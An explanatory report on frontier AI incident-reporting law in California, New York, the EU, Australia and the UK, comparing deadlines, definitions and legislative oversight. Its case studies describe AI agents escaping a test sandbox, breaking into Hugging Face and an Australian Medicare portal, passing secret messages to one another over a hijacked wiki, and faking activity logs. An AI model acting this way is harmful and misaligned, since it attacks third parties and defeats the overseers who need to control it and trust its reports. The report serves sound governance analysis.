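# Reporting to legislatures under frontier AI laws: annual reports and prompt notice of incidents

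## What does it mean to report to a legislature on frontier AI?

Reporting to a legislature on frontier AI means that a government tells elected lawmakers what has gone wrong with the most capable AI systems, what tests of them have found, and how the state itself uses them. Much of this information starts out inside the companies that build the systems, so reporting depends on two duties. The company must tell a public agency when something serious happens, and the agency, or the minister responsible for it, must tell the legislature. California and New York now have laws with a version of each duty, and both laws set much stricter requirements for what companies tell the agency than for what the agency tells lawmakers.

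### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 as examples in March 2025, but newer models have since overtaken both. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so lawmakers use the computing power spent on training instead. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, covers general-purpose models whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same threshold. Both laws place heavier duties on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

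A serious incident is an event grave enough to trigger a legal duty to report. California and New York call it a "critical safety incident" and recognise four kinds:

- theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its output), if death or injury results;
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 people dead or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single event of certain types;
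- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

An AI agent that attacked a power company without human supervision and wrecked $2 billion worth of equipment would qualify. The EU's AI Act sets a different threshold. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), the Act's definition of a "serious incident" includes a single death, an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and a breach of fundamental-rights law.

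A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Suppose thieves copy a model's weights and the police recover them before anyone uses them. Nobody is hurt, so under California's definition the developer would probably not have to report the theft. Sidhu and colleagues point out that other high-risk industries systematically collect reports of near misses and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

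An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. Testers might place a model in a sealed-off network, instruct it to break into a practice server, and record how far it gets. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body without regulatory powers, tests models before and after release. Evaluations can miss failures that testers didn't think to look for, which is one reason to collect incident reports as well.

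An evaluation can also turn into an incident. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing, describes how AI agents from OpenAI escaped their testing environment during an internal evaluation in the summer of 2026. They reached the internet, hacked into the machine learning company Hugging Face and tried to hide what they had done. It is arguable whether such an event meets the Californian definition. Without deaths or vast damage, the answer would depend on the deception clause, which raises the questions of whether the agents deceived OpenAI itself, whether the test was designed to elicit that conduct, and how much the episode raised catastrophic risk.

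### The chain of information and its two clocks

Information about an incident passes from the developer to a receiving agency, then to a minister (where there is one), and then to the legislature, its committees and the public. It can stop at any of these points.

A developer can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, and automated monitoring misses many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of failures in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

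In California, the developer reports an incident to the Office of Emergency Services. The report gives the date, why the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of the model. The Office must review it. The Office or the state's Attorney General "may" then send it to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after weighing risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The Legislature gave itself a right to a yearly report, starting in 2027, but not to notice of any particular incident. Because the yearly report contains "anonymized and aggregated" information, lawmakers could learn that four incidents took place without learning which companies were involved.

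In New York, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services does the reporting, and it can choose to share incident reports with other government bodies. Starting in 2028, it will send a yearly report to the governor, the party leaders in both houses, and the chairs and ranking members (the senior members from the other party) of two named technology committees. Naming the committees makes clear which ones receive the report, but it doesn't ensure that they use it well.

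The public has the least access to the incident reports. Both states exempt them from their public-records laws, so a journalist cannot obtain one by request.

In California, the Office might also have little to put in its annual report if it designates a federal reporting standard as a substitute for the state's own, as it may do. A developer that follows the federal standard then counts as complying with state law, even if that standard does not require any report to California. New York allows the same substitution but requires developers to send the state office a copy of whatever they send to federal authorities, at the same time.

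California gives developers 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to the agency, and New York's final law, signed in March 2026 and taking effect on 1 January 2027, gives them 72 hours, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley. Neither state has set a deadline for the government to tell lawmakers about an individual incident once the agency receives the report.

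Suppose a developer discovers an incident on 10 January 2027, just after California's Office has sent lawmakers its first annual report. The developer must report the incident to the Office by 25 January. If the Office reports each January, lawmakers may not hear of the incident until January 2028, almost a year after the Office did. They could wait even longer, because the annual report covers only incidents that the Office has reviewed, and the law sets no deadline for the review.

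### Four duties under one name

"Transparency" is a loose word, and people use it for at least four separate duties.

| Duty | Who owes it | To whom | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish safety documents | Developer | Everyone | At or before a model's release; large developers also publish a safety framework | Same |
| Notify an agency of an incident | Developer | Receiving agency | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
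| Notify the legislature promptly | Agency or minister | Legislature | No duty; the agency may pass reports on | No duty; the agency may pass reports on |
| Report annually | Agency or minister | Legislature | From 2027 | From 2028 |

Published safety documents give the company's own account of its model at the time of release, with redactions where the company can justify them. Lawmakers can read these documents like anyone else, but the documents cannot cover an incident that happens six months later. The company reports that incident to an agency in confidence, so it can fulfill both duties without the legislature learning anything about the incident.

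Large developers also send the agency a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models. These summaries may be the most informative documents in the system, because they cover models that may not be public yet. California's annual incident report does not have to mention them, but New York's office may include anything in its report that it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models.

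The California Legislature also requires a yearly anonymised report from the Attorney General on whistleblower disclosures, and yearly advice from the Department of Technology on whether the law's definitions still fit the technology. A large developer that fails to report an incident can be fined up to $1 million in California, and up to $3 million for a repeat violation in New York. Neither law, however, penalises an agency that reports late to lawmakers.

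### Why lawmakers need a right to be told

Lawmakers can ask companies for information. *Congressional Oversight Manual* (Wilhelm, Garvey and Davis, 2021), a guide for congressional staff, explains that the US Supreme Court has described Congress's power to investigate as broad and inherent in lawmaking. But a committee can ask only about what it suspects, and an incident inside an AI company may leave no outward sign.

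When a legislature has to ask for information, the executive also gets to judge what to hand over. After a coalition of Native American tribes defeated a US force under General Arthur St. Clair in 1791, the House of Representatives opened what historians generally consider the first congressional investigation of the executive. President Washington and his cabinet debated how to answer the House's request for papers, and Washington concluded that the executive should supply what the public good permitted and refuse anything whose disclosure would injure the public. He cooperated on that occasion. Wilhelm and colleagues trace two lasting precedents to the episode, that presidents should normally comply and that they may sometimes decline. A statutory duty to report narrows that discretion, because officials can still argue for exceptions but no longer decide whether to report at all.

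Political scientists treat the difficulty of legislative oversight as a principal-agent problem. A principal hands a task to an agent whom it cannot fully observe, and the agent ends up knowing more than the principal does. Magazinnik's MIT lectures, *Introduction to the American Political Process*, give Congress and the federal bureaucracy as a standard case. With frontier AI, the legislature knows less than the agency, and the agency knows less than the developer. Developers are especially hard to observe. Bommasani and colleagues found "systemic opacity" across the industry, with information lacking on security practices, testing before release and effects afterwards.

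Scholars disagree about how much harm this does. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes two sides of the debate. Some scholars assume that expert officials will systematically mislead legislators, so that delegating a decision amounts to giving it up. Others point to the amount of oversight that legislatures carry out and trust it to control officials. The case for a duty to report does not depend on the first view, because a busy agency with no deadline can leave lawmakers uninformed without misleading anybody.

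### Police patrols and fire alarms

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) gives the best-known account of how legislatures watch the executive. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress examines a sample of what agencies do, on its own initiative, to find violations and discourage new ones, as in yearly budget hearings. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine agencies' decisions, complain about them and seek a remedy. Congress then acts when somebody complains. Wilhelm and colleagues give a fire alarm example from 2014, when CNN and an inspector general exposed long waits for care in the veterans' health service, and deaths among those waiting. Congress responded with investigations and a new law.

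McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators prefer alarms to patrols. In Magazinnik's summary, they assumed that members of Congress want re-election and so look for credit and avoid blame. A patrol takes up members' time and may turn up problems that no voter cares about. An alarm shifts the work of watching onto interest groups and brings up the complaints that matter to constituents. On this view, a Congress that holds few hearings may still keep agencies accountable.

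Annual reports resemble patrols because they arrive whether or not anything has gone wrong. They can show a pattern that no single incident reveals, and an agency may stay careful because it knows a report is due. Prompt notice is more like an alarm, since a particular event triggers it and it directs lawmakers' attention to a known problem.

An annual report only partly resembles a patrol, because the legislature relies on a summary written by the agency under scrutiny instead of looking for itself. The report becomes part of a patrol only when a committee calls the agency in and questions it about what the summary left out.

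Prompt notice departs further from McCubbins and Schwartz's model, in which outsiders with a grievance and strong reason to publicize it raise the alarm. Under a duty of prompt notice, the agency would raise the alarm itself, relying on facts from the company whose AI model caused the incident, and both may prefer to keep it quiet. Outsiders also lack the tools that McCubbins and Schwartz's model gives them. Magazinnik lists access to information and standing to challenge decisions in court, but the incident reports are exempt from public-records requests, New York's law gives private citizens no right to sue over violations, and in California only the Attorney General can seek the civil penalties.

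California has two channels that are closer to a real alarm. Any member of the public can report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services, and the law protects employees who manage these risks when they take serious concerns to the Attorney General. But both channels lead to the executive branch. The Office does not have to review reports from the public, and nobody has to pass them to the Legislature.

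The political scientist Rachel Potter objects to the 1984 model on broader grounds. She argues that agencies write procedural rules, often move first, and can shape those rules to their own advantage, rather than simply carrying out Congress's wishes. Her objection has some force in New York, where the office that must report to lawmakers on the law can also make rules under it.

### Ministers and agencies

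According to Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016), the framers of the US Constitution expected Congress to follow the example of the House of Commons, which investigated the king's ministers. The two systems now work quite differently.

In a Westminster system, such as the UK's or Australia's, ministers normally sit in parliament and answer there for their departments. By convention they must give parliament accurate information and correct their mistakes, and a minister who knowingly misleads it should resign. This duty is broad and mainly political. It exists without any statute on AI, but it sets no reporting dates and doesn't list what to disclose, and ministers largely choose when to speak.

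Heads of US agencies are not members of Congress, and their duties to report to it come largely from particular statutes. Some statutes require a report every year, and others only after a specified event. Congress can back its demands with subpoenas, control of the budget and, in extreme cases, impeachment. An agency that reports what its statute requires has met its legal duty, even if lawmakers wanted to know more.

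In California or New York, a reporting law therefore creates the agency's duty to report and sets its limits. In the UK, it would add a deadline and required contents to a duty that ministers already have. The UK has no such law. In 2024 the government promised binding regulation of the most powerful models but, as Rough records, has not introduced it. A British minister could tell the Commons about an AI incident on the day they learn of it, but no frontier AI law requires the developer to inform the minister.

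## How soon must developers tell the government about an incident?

California gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident, and New York will give them 72 hours once its law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act doesn't specify a number of days, but under a voluntary code of practice, developers submit a first report within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. These deadlines apply only if the event meets the legal definition of an incident and something has triggered the countdown. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California officials concluded that the company did not have to report the breach to them.

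### The deadlines

| Law | What starts the clock | Window | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Discovering an incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
| California, imminent danger | Discovering that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | A suitable authority, such as the police | Same |
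| New York, RAISE Act | Determining that an incident has occurred, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it has | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| New York, imminent danger | Same as California | 24 hours | Same as California | Same as above |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Not specified | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
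| EU code of practice | Becoming aware of the model's involvement | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | AI Office | None of its own |

The 24-hour rule requires the developer to tell "an authority" suited to the incident, according to the text of the law reproduced by Counsel Stack. That authority could be a local police force, though CalMatters (2025) described the rule as a duty to report to the state. The Office of Emergency Services, which usually receives incident reports and writes the annual report for lawmakers, may therefore learn of the most dangerous incidents after the police do. New York's rule has almost the same wording.

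In the EU, Article 55 covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones. Their providers must send the European Commission's AI Office "relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures", in the wording given in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, sets a deadline for each kind of harm:

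- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law.

The code allows more time to report a death than a cyberattack, probably because a cyberattack can still be spreading while the company investigates, whereas it may take days to connect a death to a model. The code also calls for an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

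The penalties differ even more than the deadlines. For high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, Latham & Watkins put the EU fine for failing to report at up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found that the same fines apply to breaches of Article 55. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of €300 million in the EU, compared with $1 million in California. An earlier version of the Californian bill allowed up to $10 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Both states fine only large developers, so a smaller company with a frontier model must report its incidents but does not face this penalty if it fails to.

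### What starts the clock

California's reporting period starts when the developer discovers a critical safety incident, but the law does not define discovery. It could be when engineers first notice something strange, a week later when they work out what happened, or a week after that when the company's lawyers tell them it meets the legal definition.

Suppose engineers see signs on 1 March 2027 that a model has tampered with its monitoring. They confirm it on 10 March, and on 20 March the lawyers conclude that the episode is a critical safety incident. California requires a report within 15 days of discovery. If the company discovered the incident on 1 March, the report is due on 16 March. If discovery means the lawyers' conclusion, the report is due on 4 April, 19 days later.

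New York's law leaves less room for delay. In the text published by the New York State Senate, the 72 hours run from "a determination" that an incident has occurred, or from when the developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. A developer can choose when to make a determination, but it has much less control over when its staff learn the facts, and a court can check that date in the company's records. In the example, the engineers' confirmation on 10 March would probably support a reasonable belief, which would make the report due on 13 March, a week before the lawyers finish. The law does not specify which moment applies when the two differ, but the earlier one is the more natural reading, because the reasonable-belief test would be useless if a developer could always wait for its own determination.

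New York can also clarify the point later. The Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules under the Act, while California's law gives its agency no such power, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The firm advises developers to make sure their staff can tell a technical bug from a critical safety incident in time to meet the 72-hour deadline. This suggests that classifying the event, rather than writing the report, may take most of the three days.

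Under the EU code, the reporting period begins when the company becomes aware that its model was involved in an incident, and the code covers suspected causes as well as proven ones. The AI Act's separate rules for high-risk systems are similar. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), their deadlines begin once the provider knows of a potentially serious incident and finds a causal link to its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one.

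All of these triggers depend on what the developer knew, which outsiders can rarely check. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. Even a one-hour window that began when OpenAI learned of its role would therefore have opened only after Hugging Face had stopped the attack. OpenAI may also have had earlier warnings. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the company acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. The outside investigators OpenAI let in could study only the period from 26 June to 13 July, and they agreed not to examine how well the company had investigated. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, called it "an open question" what OpenAI knew and when. A regulator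 would need the power to find this out in order to enforce a deadline.

### Does a break-in count if nobody is hurt?

The Hugging Face breach is a good test of the definitions because the agents damaged another company's security without injuring anyone. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. The models worked in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where they could reach only an internal service that fetched software packages. KQED reports that they exploited an unknown flaw in that service, moved from machine to machine inside OpenAI's network and reached the internet. They reasoned that Hugging Face might have the answers to their test and broke in using stolen credentials and other methods.

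According to Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), California, New York and Illinois's SB 315 all define a critical safety incident in the same words. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, such as "death or bodily injury", and the breach fits none of those three.

That leaves the deception category, which has three conditions, and Arnold and Llerena doubt that the breach meets all of them. The model must use "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls or monitoring. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, the research nonprofits METR and Redwood Research published their investigation of the breach. According to Mission Local's account of it, the agents left one another secret messages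 and faked parts of their activity logs. This makes the case for deception much stronger than it looked in July.

The deception must also occur outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". That exclusion arguably doesn't apply to OpenAI's test, which was designed to measure hacking skill in a sealed environment, not to find out whether models would deceive the company or attack a real business. KQED wrote that California's law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the law's wording is narrower than that.

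The hardest condition to meet is that the deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena point out that the breach caused limited financial damage and no injuries, far less than 50 casualties or a billion dollars of losses. But the statutory definition of catastrophic risk includes two kinds of conduct that closely resemble what happened: a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading its developer's control. A lawyer could argue that an agent doing both at once demonstrates that the larger disaster is more likely, but no court has ruled on the question.

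California's Office of Emergency Services took the narrower view. Its deputy director for homeland security, Jonathan Snow, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. About two weeks later, METR and Redwood published their findings about the hidden messages and faked logs, and the Office has not publicly explained whether those findings change its answer. A spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That aim is reasonable, since a state agency has little use for a notice about every stolen laptop, but an AI agent that escapes its developer's control and attacks another company is a different kind of event.

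Legislators deliberately narrowed some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm", according to the analysis for the California Legislature. Arnold and Llerena object that, under the current definition, a developer must settle difficult questions about deception and future risk before reporting anything, even though reports are meant to gather the facts that would settle them. They would require reports of model theft and loss of control even when nobody is hurt. They would also require reports of unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced capability in fields such as biology and hacking, and security failures. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

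A simpler break-in would be even further from meeting the definition. After the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own evaluation runs and found three cases in which Claude models had entered other organisations' live systems. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that a configuration error had left the test environments connected to the internet, and that the models got in through weak passwords or unprotected access points. If no model deceived Anthropic, neither state's law covers the episode, even though the models broke into three organisations' systems.

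The EU's definition is broader but less clear. Besides deaths, disrupted infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights, it covers serious harm to health, property or the environment. In the wording that DLA Piper (2025) quote, an incident may lead to the harm "directly or indirectly". A break-in with no injuries could qualify if it exposed personal data or did enough damage to the victim's systems, though DLA Piper note that many of the Act's terms are vague or undefined. The code of practice is much clearer, because its five-day category explicitly includes cyberattacks. A company that has signed the code would struggle to argue that its agents' attack on another firm was not something it had promised to report.

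Commentators also disagree over whether the AI Act applies to testing at all. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, notes that Article 2(8) exempts testing before a model goes on the market, and that the reporting duty in Article 55 is linked to market access. Hardwareluxx, citing Euronews, reports that specialists consider the Act inapplicable for this reason, while a Commission official believes it can apply when a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents took their test into the real world when they attacked a live company. OpenAI also described only one of its models as pre-release, and the other, GPT-5.6 Sol, is harder to fit within the exemption. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that this breach was reportable under the Act but that future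 ones may not be.

### What OpenAI reported, and to whom

No public record has emerged of any incident report filed under SB 53, including one about the Hugging Face breach. This is only weak evidence that no one has filed one, because the reports are confidential and Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the web page where developers submit them, doesn't show how many it has received. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local. The first official count may come in the annual report that Cal OES must produce from January 2027. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities about the breach, but did not name them.

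More is known about reporting in Europe. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that the company had notified the Commission, according to Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. A week later, according to TVN24's *OpenAI i Anthropic muszą złożyć wyjaśnienia. UE reaguje na incydenty z AI*, officials said that both OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about their incidents before the public knew. Both companies reported before the Commission could fine them, since its powers to enforce these rules did not begin until 2 August.

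OpenAI's reporting of other incidents has been less consistent. Between 11 May and 2 July, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a German website for software developers, as a private message board. Four independent researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). On 7 September, Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about the wiki but would not say when it had arrived. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* calls the timing the central question, because the law requires reports "without undue delay". Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, lists the wiki as an incident that OpenAI did not report, but the spokesman's confirmation is better evidence.

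Euractiv's main finding concerns another incident, in which independent researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online library of software packages, in May and tried to exploit a security flaw. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed a formal report. OpenAI says that the agents used the site for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the alleged attempts to exploit the flaw. If OpenAI is right, it may have had nothing to report. But OpenAI is assessing its own agents' conduct, and the AI Office would have known less about it if outsiders had not investigated.

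OpenAI has also argued that the industry has no established standard for disclosing unintended behaviour during training or testing, according to PYMNTS. This is largely true of public disclosure but less convincing for reports to the EU, since the Commission published a reporting template in November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office is now investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigation may test how far the Act's reporting duty extends.

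### Deadlines in twenty jurisdictions

Few other governments have set a deadline. As of 30 July 2026, Schwab and colleagues examined rules on serious incidents involving general-purpose AI in 20 jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU, the UK, Brazil, India, Japan and South Korea. They found 27 operative provisions that require or recommend some kind of reporting. Half of the jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own, although two of those, France and Germany, are subject to EU law.

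The survey sorts the 27 provisions into five groups by timing. Some state a period in hours or days. Some require "immediate" or "prompt" reports without stating a period, and some take their timing from an older reporting system, such as the one for financial incidents. Others leave the period to rules that have not been written yet, and the rest don't mention timing. Only six provisions state a period. Two guidelines from India's computer emergency response team allow six hours, and a Brazilian rule on generative AI in the courts allows 72. The other three are European: the AI Act's schedule for high-risk systems, a 2026 amendment that extends the schedule to reports sent directly to the AI Office, and the code of practice.

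Schwab and colleagues go a little too far when they argue that a reporting duty without a deadline "has no point at which it can be breached". If a company reported a death a year after learning of it, a court could surely find that it had delayed unduly. But regulators would have to argue each case on its facts, and a company deciding whether to report this week or next month would have no date to work towards.

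Penalties are also rare. Nineteen of the 27 provisions attach no consequence to a failure to report, and only three, all in EU law, carry fines. India has left out penalties on purpose in two cases. Its guidelines for a national AI incident database promise that reporting will carry no threat of a penalty, and an advisory report on AI in finance recommends a "tolerant, good-faith approach" to encourage companies to come forward. Outside the EU, the survey found no binding duty in force that requires the company behind a model to report serious AI incidents. (It excluded the United States and China, so California's law does not count.)

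None of the 20 jurisdictions has a binding duty to report near misses, but two non-binding documents come close. Under South Korea's guidelines, financial companies should report immediately when an AI incident that could threaten the financial system "may occur". The EU code defines a near miss, but developers are expected to report one only if they have reasonable grounds to believe that it seriously undermines their earlier case for the model's safety. The Korean test is stricter because reporting doesn't depend on whether the event changes the company's view of its own product, but it applies only to financial companies.

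Several countries, including India, Israel and South Korea, route reports about AI through systems built for cyberattacks, data breaches or financial crime. These systems have experienced staff and existing powers, but Schwab and colleagues warn that they also keep their old criteria for what must be reported. An AI incident that exposes no personal data, interrupts no service and involves no suspicious payment may not require a report to anyone, however serious it is.

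### Do short deadlines produce worse reports?

The main objection to a short deadline is that the company knows very little when it has to report. In the first three days, its engineers are trying to stop the damage and its lawyers are worried about the consequences of an early mistake. The company is therefore likely to submit a report that contains few facts and no admissions.

The Hugging Face breach gives this objection some support. OpenAI's first public account, on 21 July, described a combination of models that had gone looking for test answers. An outside investigation published in late August found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a shared message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. A report written in July might have missed the scale of the attack. Allowing 15 days from 21 July wouldn't have solved the problem either, because that deadline would have fallen on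 5 August, about three weeks before the investigators published. Still, the company could explain a good deal by then, since two OpenAI employees gave a forty-minute reconstruction of the breach at a security conference in Las Vegas that day, according to Küsters.

This pattern favours staged reports. Arnold and Llerena suggest that where a fast report would interfere with fixing the problem, the law could require only a simple notice at first, with a fuller account once the company has resolved the incident or when officials ask for it. The EU already stages its reports. Taylor Wessing note that the AI Act explicitly permits an incomplete first report on a high-risk system, and the code of practice requires updates and a final report. The EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity requires an early warning within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of the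 notification.

California and New York require only the first half of this arrangement, a short report of a few basic facts that a developer could write in an afternoon. A developer that learns more "may" file an amended report but doesn't have to, so it could send four lines on the third day and nothing after that. The objection that early reports contain little is therefore a stronger argument for requiring a follow-up than for extending the first deadline.

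Deadlines can also vary with the severity of the incident, so that companies have to hurry only when speed would help someone. California and New York do this simply, with the 24-hour rule, and the EU code does it in more detail. Arnold and Llerena think companies could report events like the Hugging Face breach more slowly, provided that the government eventually gets the important information. They may be underrating the value of speed in that case. Hugging Face did not know for several days whose agents had attacked it, and other companies could not know whether they would be attacked next.

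Data breaches offer the best evidence on the effects of introducing a short reporting deadline. Since May 2018, the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has required companies to report most breaches of personal data within 72 hours, where feasible. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office, in *GDPR: One Year On* (2019), recorded about 14,000 reports in roughly the first year, up from about 3,300 in an earlier year. Of the about 12,000 cases it closed, more than 80% required no further action from the organisation, and fewer than 0.5% led to an improvement plan or a fine.

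These figures support both sides. Regulators received a very large number of reports, most of which needed no follow-up, as critics of short deadlines would predict. But companies that feared being punished for reporting seldom were. The figures also can't isolate the effect of the 72-hour deadline, because the GDPR made reporting compulsory for most organisations at the same time. Too many reports are less of a risk for frontier AI, since only a handful of companies train models above the legal threshold. An agency could read every report they filed, even under a much broader definition of an incident.

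Defensive reports are harder to prevent than incomplete ones, because a company has good reason to be cautious if its own words can be used to punish it. According to act legal, the European Commission has tried to reassure companies that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. New York's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk exempts those a developer made reasonably and in good faith. But the reporting sections of both state laws protect reports mainly from public-records requests, and they don't stop officials from using a report as evidence. In New York, the office that receives the reports must consider sending them to the Attorney General, the official who can sue the developer.

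The US Congress went further for cyberattacks. Under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, companies must report major incidents within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has occurred, a test very close to New York's, and must promptly add substantial new information. In return, nobody can use the report itself as evidence in court, and regulators generally can't base enforcement on information they obtained solely through it, so a company risks little by reporting candidly. Investigators can still use the same evidence if they find it elsewhere, such as in the company's server logs.

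## What happened in Australia and the UK without such a law?

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the government 83 days later, by emailing a mailbox for tip-offs from the public, and the prime minister announced the breach two weeks after that. No Australian law on AI required OpenAI to report the breach or the prime minister to announce it. The government has since promised to make developers report incidents rapidly, but its published plan would not require ministers to report to parliament. British developers have no general duty to report AI incidents either, and a committee of MPs has asked the UK government to create one.

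### What the agent did

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a timeline of the breach based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. OpenAI was running an internal test in which its agent researched public spending on medicine. The agent lacked the usual safeguards on OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal where researchers look up aggregated figures. Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare, runs the portal.

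The agent first used the portal as any researcher would. When the portal refused it certain information, it found another way in. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles as saying that it chose to "scale the fence". OpenAI's security team later told Services Australia that the agent had discovered it could send instructions through the public interface and make the server carry them out, without an account or a password. The agent read parts of the portal's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. An intruder who can run instructions and write files on a server may be able to alter or delete what is there as well as read it.

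OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or passwords, or that it had kept a way to get back in. Ministers agreed that the harm was small. By comparison, hackers who attacked the insurer Medibank in 2022 exposed data on about 9.7 million people, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The Medicare breach is notable because it may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

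The agent may also have used three other government sites: the Institute's own, New South Wales's crime statistics bureau and Victoria's health department. Marles said these contacts appeared "entirely normal" because the agent had obtained only public information. That description now seems too generous for the Institute's site, since the tabled papers show that the agent had tried to get non-public data there. A law that covered only successful break-ins would miss an attempt like this, even though the agent later succeeded in doing the same thing elsewhere.

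### Who learned of it, and when

| Date in eastern Australia | Days after the break-in | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | 0 | The agent breaks into the portal |
| 12 August at the latest | 54 | OpenAI's security team records the incident |
| 10 September | 83 | OpenAI emails Services Australia |
| 11 September | 84 | Agency staff find the email |
| 15 September | 88 | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline |
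| 17 September | 90 | The agency briefs advisers to Katy Gallagher, the Minister for Government Services |
| 19 September | 92 | Gallagher's team tells the prime minister's office |
| 24 September | 97 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public |
| 23 November | 157 | Gallagher releases the papers to parliament |

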